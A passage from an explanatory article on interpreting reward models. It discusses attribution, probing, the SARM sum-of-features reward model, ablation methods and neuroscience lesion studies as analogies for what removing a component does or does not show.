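| The topic of the prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| A correct final answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Length | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

The topic component supplies 73% of response A's reward but doesn't affect the choice between A and B. The length component adds 0.5 to A's reward but adds more to B's. Running direct attribution on the reward difference fixes both problems. Each component's contribution is then w · (cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B)), and the constant b drops out.

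The final normalisation step complicates attribution because it divides the state by a measure of its overall size, which varies from response to response. If a component adds the same output c to the states for two responses, with w · c = 5, and the sizes are 2 and 2.5, it contributes 2.5 to one reward and 2.0 to the other. So a component can account for a small share of the difference in reward even when its output is the same for both responses.

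Input attribution is harder to apply to pairs of responses. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, but a reward of zero has no special meaning if any constant can be added to all rewards. The natural baseline for one response is the other response, but the two usually have different words in different positions, so there is no sensible straight line between them. The method works best when one response is a copy of the other with a few words replaced. Direct attribution avoids this problem because every response, whatever its length, ends in a single state of the same size.

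### Is attribution causal?

Sharkey and colleagues write that attribution methods are necessary for causal explanations, whereas collecting the passages that most activate a component yields only correlations. Nadaf calls direct attribution "observational" and uses "causal" only for patching. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) goes further and says that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute "associational quantities".

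These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Sharkey and colleagues count methods that remove or alter inputs as attribution, whereas Nadaf is discussing the sum of dot products.

A plain gradient is a local derivative. It gives the effect of a very small change to one input of the network while the others stay fixed, and computing it takes no dataset. That is a causal claim, though a narrow one. For larger changes it is only an approximation, which may be poor, as the zeros for min(1, a + b) show. (Researchers also use gradients as a cheap approximation to patching.)

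The word "associational" makes more sense if causation means causation in the world. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) explicitly distinguishes this from causation within an algorithm, where the inputs cause the output however those features are related outside the computer. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version of Shapley values that takes the outside relations into account. Suppose a policy starts to show its working, which also makes its responses longer. An attribution that holds length fixed describes how the reward model responds to the worked steps, but predicting how the policy's reward would change requires letting length grow too.

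Direct attribution expresses the reward as a sum of terms, one for each component, but these terms support only a limited causal claim. If a researcher subtracts a component's output from the final state and leaves everything else unchanged, including the rescaling, the reward falls by exactly that component's term. Removing the component during the run also changes what later layers receive, so the effect on the reward can differ. Nadaf found that direct attributions and patching effects ranked the components very differently.

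The comparison with recording from neurons also fails here, because an electrode can show that a neuron fires during a decision but not how strongly it is connected to whatever makes the decision. In a reward model, the last connection is the weight list w. Anyone with the model can read w, so there is no need to infer the direct path.

### SARM, a reward that is a sum of features

Even an exact contribution from an MLP doesn't reveal which attribute the MLP responds to. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model, SARM, whose parts should be easier to name. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, using the state at the last token of its input. Then they discarded all the layers above, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and attached one weight to each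 feature. Finally they trained the lower layers and these weights on a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

Because no layers come after the features, a feature's direct contribution is its whole effect. Setting an active feature to zero changes the reward by exactly wᵢzᵢ, as long as this happens after the model has selected its most active features. If it happens before, the model selects the next most active feature instead. The features of a sparse autoencoder fitted to a finished reward model add up only to an approximation of the reward. This is true even of the autoencoder in Beigi and colleagues' work, which is trained to keep errors along the reward direction small.

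SARM guarantees that its features' contributions add up to the reward, but not that the features' labels are accurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from passages that activate it. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but one of its three sample passages is an ordinary closing offer to answer further questions. The same sentence about reusable code appears among the samples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The researchers acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

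Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 73.6 to 68.4, which is still above ArmoRM's 66.5. The reward in that version is still exactly a weighted sum, but there is no reason to expect the quantities being summed to be interpretable.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with the preferred responses in a set of safety data and multiplied its weight by a constant. The rewards of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while those of all other responses barely changed. The formula already determines how the reward changes wherever the feature is active, so the experiment mainly shows where the feature is active. The other responses also include both rejected responses to safety prompts and all responses to other prompts,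 so a rise in the rewards of the rejected safety responses could be hard to see. Such a rise would shrink the effect on the difference in reward between preferred and rejected safety responses.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raised a more general objection to input attribution in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They asked whether a user can infer from an input's score what would happen if that input changed. Their theorems apply to every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and the common Shapley method SHAP meet both conditions.

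Two imaginary reward models show the difficulty. Both depend only on length and give 0 to an empty response and 1 to a 200-word response. In the first, the reward rises steadily with length. In the second, it rises to 2 at 100 words and then falls by 1 for every further 100. If the baseline is an empty response, completeness requires an attribution score of 1 for length in both models, but lengthening the 200-word response would raise the first model's reward and lower the second's.

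The theorem generalises this. Choose any attribution score and any behaviour near the input, and a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Being able to represent simple piecewise-linear functions is flexible enough, and ordinary neural networks can do that. It follows that for any test based only on the score,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate at which the test detects an effect that exists, and specificity is the guaranteed rate at which it correctly reports no effect. The test does no better than random guessing. The plain gradient, however, passes a test of whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input.

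The theorem is about the worst case, and attribution scores may be more reliable on trained networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. The networks were small and none was a language model, so it is unclear how bad the problem is for reward models.

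The theorem also has an exception for linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly. SARM's reward is linear in its features, so a feature's score predicts how changing that feature would affect the reward. The score doesn't predict the effect of changing the text, because the layers between the text and the features are not linear.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead of individual inputs. In the min(1, a + b) example, the pair gets a score of 1 and removing it lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so the score matches the effect of removal. It is difficult, however, to know which inputs belong together.

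*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that if two correlated inputs are equally useful, then for any model in which one ranks higher, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does. So even if attribution correctly ranks length above detail in one reward model, the ranking may not hold in another trained on the same kind of data.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times on altered inputs to answer it. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs detect a real effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a reward model, each run scores one edited response, which takes little compute, but writing edits that change only one attribute is harder.

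## If a probe can read an attribute from a reward model, does the model use it?

Attribution divides a reward among tokens or components rather than attributes. A probe tests whether a named attribute, such as verbosity, can be read from the network's internal activity. People often conclude that the network uses any attribute a probe can read.

### Training and scoring a probe

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo et al., 2026) probed 16 models for six attributes: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each attribute, it merged existing ratings of responses into two classes, such as "succinct" and "verbose". The frozen reward model turns each response into a final hidden state h. The probe has one list of weights per class, takes the dot product of each list with h, and picks the class with the larger result. The verbosity probe learned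 its weights from 14,735 responses, and its score was the share of 1,038 new responses it classified correctly.

FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, scored 79.5% on verbosity. If 80% of the responses were succinct, a probe that ignored h and always answered "succinct" would do as well. Three of the 16 models scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity and none did better, and five scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. A probe would probably get these repeated scores by always choosing the more common class. If so, the verbosity score is no evidence that the probe found anything in FsfairX. Its harmlessness score of 83.2% is better evidence, since two other models scored only 54.5%.

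A probe that beats guessing may still have learned the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. The probes had to predict the word's part of speech from that list, choosing among 45 tags. A probe could score well by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo cannot contain tags that were drawn at random after it was trained, so a probe can learn them only by memorising.

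| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 to 96.6), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 to 26.0).

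*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that needs no control task. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the network's activity, and a probe that has to memorise the labels needs more bits.

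A control task for another kind of network needs random labels that follow whatever the probe might be recognising instead of the attribute. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probe might have been recognising a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gave all states at a position the same random label. With a reward model, the labels would often need to follow the prompt. If responses to easy prompts are mostly correct and those to hard prompts mostly wrong, a probe can predict correctness by recognising the prompt. Giving all responses to a prompt the same random label would measure how well the probe can do that.

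### The decoder's dictum

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes a large difference from the control task as a sign that the network really encodes the property. Neuroscientists train linear classifiers to decode brain scans, and they have argued for years about what a success means. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the "decoder's dictum", their name for many researchers' inference that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents the information. Activity represents information only if it carries the information and the brain uses it.

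The case for the dictum is that a neuron adds up weighted inputs, much as a linear classifier does. A neuron receiving a region's output could therefore probably read anything that such a classifier can read from the region. This is why researchers avoid nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not use.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that even a linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual area, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet one study reported a classification accuracy of 86% from V1 and 65% from V5/MT. Later work traced the better decoding from V1 to a bias in its response to certain directions, which has little to do with how its cells encode motion. A failure to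 decode is no more reliable as evidence that the information is absent. In macaques, single cells in some face areas distinguish one face from another, but a classifier working from scans of the same areas could not.

One defence of decoding ties it to behaviour. When volunteers judged shapes in an experiment, a classifier could decode the shape's category from two visual areas. In one area it succeeded only on trials that the volunteers got right, which suggests that they were relying on that area. Ritchie and colleagues think this is better evidence but still not enough, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) are more favourable. They think decoding is useful because it can reveal information that downstream neurons might use, though they agree that a decoder is not in general a model of how the brain processes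 information.

A probe on a network avoids one of these problems. A brain scanner blurs together many thousands of neurons, so a classifier may be using patterns that no neuron receives. A probe reads exactly the numbers that the next layer receives, and that layer begins by taking weighted sums of them, as a linear probe does. So the network could almost certainly use what a linear probe finds.

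A reward model may not use an attribute that a probe can read from it. For the final hidden state h, we can check this without an experiment, because only the component of h along the reward direction affects the reward. If the final states of verbose and succinct responses differ only at right angles to that direction, a probe can separate them perfectly, but the difference doesn't change the reward.

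Wang and colleagues overlook this when they infer which attributes a reward model relies on. For each attribute, they sort final states into clusters and find the centre of each. If a new response's state lies close to a centre, they conclude that its reward relies more on that attribute. But every direction contributes equally to the distance, including those that have no effect on the reward. The distances may well help to judge how far to trust a reward, as they report, but that could be true even if the model didn't use the attributes.

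### Weights that cancel noise

Another tempting inference is that the components with the largest weights in a probe are the ones that hold the attribute. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this fails, using two measurement channels:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal the experimenter wants and d is a distraction, such as the heartbeat. Subtracting gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best linear decoder has weights 1 and −1. The second channel contains no signal, but it gets as large a weight as the first because it cancels the distraction.

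In a reward model, x₁ could be a neuron that responds to correctness plus length, and x₂ one that responds to length alone. A short correct response might give (3, 2) and a long wrong one (5, 5). The first neuron alone ranks the wrong response higher. A probe with weights 1 and −1 gives 1 for the correct response and 0 for the wrong one. But a researcher who called the probe's high-weight neurons "correctness neurons" would include one that responds only to length.

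Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that channel and the decoder's output, divided by the variance of the output. If s and d vary independently, this gives

cov(x₁, s) / var(s) = 1

cov(x₂, s) / var(s) = 0

The new pattern, (1, 0), correctly shows which channel contains the signal, but it still doesn't show whether the rest of the system uses that channel.

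The same caution applies to the reward direction, which is also a list of weights. If a reward model computes x₁ − x₂, its reward depends only on correctness. Direct attribution would still give the length neuron a negative contribution, larger for longer responses, as if the model penalised length. A researcher who fixed that neuron at a constant value to remove a length bias would create one, because nothing would then cancel the length in x₁.

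### Deleting what the probe reads

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by deleting that information and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe for an attribute and remove from the network's state the directions that the probe reads. They repeat this with new probes until no linear probe can beat guessing. They then run the rest of the network on the altered state and measure how much worse it performs.

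One study tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words, by deleting information that a probe could read. A probe could tell from BERT's state whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing. Deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but its last step did not depend on them. Across the six kinds of linguistic information in the study, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the information's importance for the task, although six cases are too few to establish much.

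The method has two controls. Deleting anything from a state may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also delete the same number of random directions. They also give the deleted attribute back to the network as an explicit label, retrain the layers that follow, and check whether performance recovers.

The random control was important. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments and compared the original deletion method with newer ones. Mean projection, one of the newer methods, removes a single direction per class, which is the average state for that class minus the average for all the others. The figures are BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% with nothing deleted.

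| Information deleted | Original method | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

The original method applied 779 deletions to remove grammatical roles, although BERT's state has only 768 numbers. Random deletions on that scale did even more damage, so the drop to 8.7% isn't evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. Mean projection needed only 41 deletions, and the same number of random deletions did almost no damage. BERT does use grammatical roles, but removing them lowers performance by about 15 points, rather than the 85 suggested by the original method.

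The label control can pass even when the model does not use the attribute. In the earlier example, the reward model gives 0.01 per word and nothing for correctness, and every correct response has 150 words while every incorrect one has 100. A probe for correctness would read length instead, and deleting the probe's direction would remove the difference in reward. Giving correctness back as a label would restore the difference, because the label predicts length perfectly in these data. The random control would pass too, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses correctness.

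### Readable but inert information

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count simple shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the state at an object's position more than 90% of the time. But replacing that state with one from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although the probe was less accurate.

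Some of the information a probe can read is unavoidably unused. The image model takes its answer from a separate summary position, so information that reaches an object's position too late cannot affect the answer. Similarly, a reward model's reward comes from the last token, so the final-layer states at earlier tokens cannot affect the reward, even if a probe can read the attribute from them.

A model can also use a position without using the information a probe reads there. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model that they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's state into features, then ranked the features both by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights and by how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's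 answer. Only about 12% of the features near the top of one list were near the top of the other.

Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally small sets of features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. Some difference was expected, because the researchers chose the first group by how sensitive the answer was to each feature. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. So the features that the probe reads have some effect on the model's answers, but a large weight in the probe is a poor guide to a large effect. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, deleting the directions that probes had found had about as little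 effect as deleting random ones.

Choosing which components to alter by how well a probe reads them can make a model less accurate. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found that most attention heads in a language model carry information about whether it will answer a maths problem correctly. An existing method picks the heads where this information is easiest to read and pushes their activity towards the "correct" side. On a set of competition problems, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 40.8% to 23.6%. When Dutta and colleagues instead picked heads by their predicted effect on the model's first word, accuracy on GSM8K, an easier set, rose by an average of 16 points across three models. The most readable heads did affect the model's answers, but their readability did not show what altering them would do.

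### Five style attributes in two reward models

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons that track style in two reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM. The five attributes were length, the number of paragraph breaks, overlap with the words of the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they computed the rank correlation between each attribute and each neuron's activity at the last token. For each attribute, they selected the neurons with the most positive and the most negative correlations, using a search over settings to choose how many. This gave about 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) and 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%). They then fixed these neurons at their median values whenever the model scored a response.

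They describe this in the language of causal mediation. Write m(A) for the activity of the chosen neurons on response A, and treat the reward r as depending on the response both through these neurons and by every other route. The ordinary reward difference between responses A and B is then the total effect:

total effect = r(A, m(A)) − r(B, m(B))

Fixing the neurons at m*, their medians, gives the controlled direct effect:

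controlled direct effect = r(A, m*) − r(B, m*)

For example, suppose the reward is a content score plus half of m. Response A has content 1 and m = 4, so its reward is 3. Response B has content 2 and m = 1, so its reward is 2.5. The total effect is 0.5, and A scores higher. With m fixed at 2 for both, A's reward is 2 and B's is 3, so the controlled direct effect is −1 and B scores higher.

The controlled direct effect is the reward difference without the chosen neurons. It equals the reward difference without the effect of length only if those neurons carry all of the model's response to length and nothing else, which a correlation cannot establish.

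Shinoda and colleagues tested what changed by having each reward model score five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, they made a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the higher-scoring response had more of the attribute.

| Attribute | FsfairX | FsfairX, neurons fixed | GRM | GRM, neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
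| Length | 63.19 | 63.35 | 54.85 | 51.71 |
| Paragraph breaks | 57.44 | 57.75 | 55.88 | 52.14 |
| Overlap with prompt | 54.56 | 54.24 | 55.51 | 55.99 |
| Exclamation marks | 51.95 | 53.02 | 67.61 | 61.90 |
| Bold text | 67.13 | 68.27 | 65.25 | 64.97 |

In GRM, four of the five shares fell, so the chosen neurons do affect which responses win. But the fall may not be specific to these neurons, because any disturbance that adds noise to the rewards will push the shares towards 50%. The comparisons did not include fixing an equal number of random neurons, which would have tested this. Still, GRM's accuracy on RewardBench did not fall (it went from 88.96% to 89.13%), which is evidence against general damage to the model.

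In FsfairX, four of the five shares rose slightly. The share of pairs won by the longer response rose by 0.16 percentage points, or about one pair in 600.

The researchers then trained two language models on the annotated pairs and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges their responses against GPT-4 Turbo's. The figures are win rates adjusted for length.

| Language model | FsfairX | FsfairX, neurons fixed | GRM | GRM, neurons fixed |
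|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 37.78 | 39.49 | 37.53 | 41.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.32 | 57.76 | 58.77 | 59.19 |

All four win rates rose. FsfairX's annotations favoured longer responses as much as before, so a weaker preference for length can't explain the two FsfairX gains. Those gains may come from another effect of fixing the neurons, or partly from chance differences between training runs.

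Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the shares for FsfairX barely changed because they altered fewer of its neurons. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and training, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

FsfairX may score longer responses higher because of neurons that fell below the cut-off. It may also reward something that accompanies length, such as detail, in which case longer responses will tend to score higher however many length-tracking neurons a researcher fixes. Or some of the fixed neurons may have been cancelling the effect of length on the score, like x₂ in Haufe and colleagues' example, so that fixing them offset the benefit of fixing others. The null result therefore doesn't show that length has no effect on FsfairX's scores, but it does count against the idea that the model's preference for longer responses depends mainly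 on these 1,900 neurons, unless later layers compensated for fixing them. Fixing progressively more neurons in FsfairX, with random sets of the same size for comparison, would test the researchers' explanation directly.

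## What follows when removing a component changes the reward, or fails to?

Shinoda and colleagues performed an ablation when they fixed neurons at their median values. If the reward changes when a researcher removes a component's normal output, the network needed that output to produce the original reward. People usually also want to conclude that the component has a particular job if the reward changes, and that the model doesn't use the component if the reward stays the same. Neuroscientists have drawn the same two conclusions from lesions, and each has been wrong in well-documented cases.

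### What goes in the component's place

An ablated component still has to pass some value to the rest of the network. Researchers choose that value in four main ways.

| Ablation | Replacement for the component's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | Its average over many responses | How much depends on the way its output varies between responses? |
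| Resampling | Its output on another response, picked at random | What happens if its output is realistic but unrelated to this response? |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the altered model the lowest loss | How well can the model do with no information from this component? |

Different ablation methods can give opposite answers about whether a component matters. Suppose a component's output is m = 1 on every response, and a later layer multiplies m by a quality score q to give the reward. Response A has q = 3 and response B has q = 2, so the reward difference is 1. Zero ablation sets m to 0, which gives both responses a reward of 0 and makes the component look essential. Mean ablation and resampling replace m with 1, so the rewards don't change. The reward depends on the component's output, but that output contains no information about which response is better.

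If a component only adds directly to the reward, replacing its output with any constant gives the same reward difference between two responses, because the constant cancels (apart from the effect of the final normalisation). Resampling may replace the output with different values for the two responses, so a researcher has to average over many draws.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that zero ablation is hard to justify unless zero is the component's usual value, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The mean can be unnatural too. If the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their average is the centre, an off-distribution state that no ordinary input would produce. Resampling avoids this problem for the component itself, though its combination with the rest of the network's activity may still be unusual. Optimal ablation cannot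 raise the loss more than zero or mean ablation does on the same data, so it is less likely to make a component look important merely because the replacement value was bad.

### Deciding without area LIP

In a much-studied experiment, a monkey watches a moving pattern for about a second, judges its overall direction, and reports its choice by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, gradually fire more or less as the monkey watches, and their firing changes faster when the motion is stronger, as one would expect if they were adding up evidence for a decision. Neurons in another area, MT, respond to the motion itself.

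In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas in two monkeys. They measured each neuron's choice probability using trials with identical motion. Choice probability is the chance that the neuron fires more on a random trial ending in its preferred choice than on a random trial ending in the other choice, so 0.5 means no relation. They then injected each area with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and tested how well the monkeys could still judge the motion.

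| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

The activity of LIP neurons predicted the monkeys' choices much better than that of MT neurons, yet silencing LIP had no clear effect on their judgement, while silencing MT severely impaired it.

A null result like this could mean that the drug failed, but Katz and colleagues confirmed with electrodes in every session that the neurons near the injection had gone silent. In a second task, the monkeys chose freely between two remembered targets. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, they chose targets on the opposite side of their visual field about 9% less often, so the injections could affect behaviour.

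Katz and colleagues also considered whether another area had taken over LIP's role. They saw no sign of recovery within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the affected side, where the LIP in the other hemisphere should help less, and again found no clear impairment. They concluded that LIP's signals are not critical for these decisions and may be feedback from elsewhere, but acknowledged that other areas working in parallel might make LIP unnecessary.

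One reply was that the experiment had tested the wrong part of the decision, because it silenced LIP neurons that respond to the location of a target. Katz and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet silenced the neurons that respond to the location of the motion. In a 2019 study by Yang Zhou and David Freedman, monkeys had to interpret an image before choosing. For example, they had to look at a green spot if dots moved up and to the left, and at a red spot if the dots moved the opposite way. Silencing LIP impaired these decisions until the drug wore off. UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* gives the researchers' explanation that LIP is more involved in making sense of images than in planning where to look.

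Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They trained two monkeys to judge motion and two to judge which of two targets had appeared first. They mapped the part of LIP that contains the relevant neurons, then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were right on about 60% of trials where that target was correct, and on 80–100% of the other trials.

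The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The neurons stayed silent throughout, so other neurons, in LIP or elsewhere, had presumably compensated. Brain scans are consistent with this. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a study in which monkeys with LIP silenced on one side sometimes still chose a target on the affected side, and on those trials several areas in both hemispheres were more active. But the compensation was specific to the practised task. At the end of the sessions, two of Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys still tended to ignore treats on the affected side.

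Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier study silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would weaken the effect and allow faster compensation. The conspicuous motion in that study may also have let the monkeys decide without adding up evidence over time. Nobody has tested these explanations by varying the injected volume in the same task. Jeurissen and colleagues also found mainly a bias towards one target, with no consistent loss of sensitivity, whereas the dramatic effect Katz and colleagues saw from silencing MT was on sensitivity. The evidence now favours a causal role for LIP in at least some of these decisions, though other neurons can take over that role.

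### Repair within a single run

A reward model's weights are fixed while it scores responses, so it can't learn to compensate after an ablation as the monkeys did. But its later layers receive the altered state and may make up for the missing output within a single run.

McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they removed a single attention layer from a language model, a later layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. Mueller groups it with "backup heads", which take over a task only when researchers remove the attention heads that normally perform it. Later work found such self-repair in several families of language models, but it was usually partial and varied widely between prompts.

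Suppose a main component adds 2 to the reward and its backup adds nothing. If a researcher removes the main component, the backup becomes active and adds 1.4.

| Removed | Fall in reward |
|---|---|
| Main component | 0.6 |
| Backup | 0 |
| Both | 2.0 |

Removing one component at a time would make the main component look minor and the backup look useless. Removing both lowers the reward by 1.4 more than the two separate removals combined, and this difference is how much the backup compensates when only the main component is removed.

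Self-repair can happen without a backup, because the final normalisation step can enlarge the other components' contributions when one is removed. Suppose that before this step the main component contributes 2, everything else contributes 6, and the size of the state is 4. The reward is (2 + 6) / 4 = 2. If removing the main component shrinks the size to 3.6, the reward becomes 6 / 3.6, or about 1.67. It falls by only 0.33, although the component's direct contribution was 2 / 4 = 0.5.

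Some pairs of brain areas can also compensate for each other's loss. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. An animal that permanently loses one of them has only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes lasting difficulty. A researcher who studied only single lesions might have concluded that neither area mattered much.

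The number of joint tests grows quickly with the number of components. There are 44,850 pairs among 300 features and about 512 million among 32,000, and redundancy may involve more than two components. Mueller suggests searching by adding one component at a time to the set under test. He also suggests the opposite experiment, imposing high activity on a component while it is inactive. A backup that has no effect when removed may still raise the reward when activated.

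It isn't clear how often redundancy hides a component completely. Mueller notes that when several components in a network have similar effects, the effects usually add up, so each component can be detected on its own. When he wrote, nobody had demonstrated a group of components in a large language model that were all active at once and all individually dispensable. The evidence for self-repair comes mainly from models that predict text. Reward models use the same kind of backbone, so they probably self-repair to some extent too, which may help explain the null result in FsfairX.

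### Damage that spreads to healthy parts

Removing a component can also change the reward by disturbing another part of the model. Neurologists call the brain's equivalent diaschisis, where damage to one area impairs a healthy area connected to it.

Otchy and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2015 by comparing temporary silencing with permanent lesions. Briefly silencing rats' motor cortex severely disrupted a practised movement. But rats recover the same skill after permanently losing their motor cortex, so the skill cannot depend on that area in the way the silencing result suggested. The researchers found the same pattern in songbirds. Silencing a nucleus called Nif disturbed the activity of a second nucleus that controls song. After a permanent lesion of Nif, the second nucleus's activity and the song both returned to normal within days.

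Damage can have such remote effects in the visual system too. Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues (2016) silenced a parietal area in monkeys while scanning their brains, in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*. Activity fell in the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, and the monkeys became worse at classifying shapes by depth. The impairment alone doesn't show whether the parietal area does part of this task itself or supplies input that the inferotemporal cortex needs.

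Recovery after a component is removed can take months. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in a song-control area of songbirds' brains. The birds' songs were badly degraded for 30 to 90 days, then closely resembled the originals, even though some activity in the area remained abnormal. An observer who stopped after a month might have concluded that singing requires those neurons.

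In a reward model, the damage spreads when a replacement value gives later layers input unlike anything in their training and they respond erratically, though they are intact themselves. The network never recovers on its own, so waiting cannot separate this disruption from the effect of losing the component. The nearest equivalent would be to retrain the network without the component, but that produces a different reward model. Varying the replacement is easier. If zero ablation greatly changes the reward difference and resampling does not, much of the first effect probably comes from the unusual value, or from a constant that the later layers need, as in the example with m = 1. The damage that random deletions did to BERT shows how large the problem can be.

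### A Donkey Kong transistor

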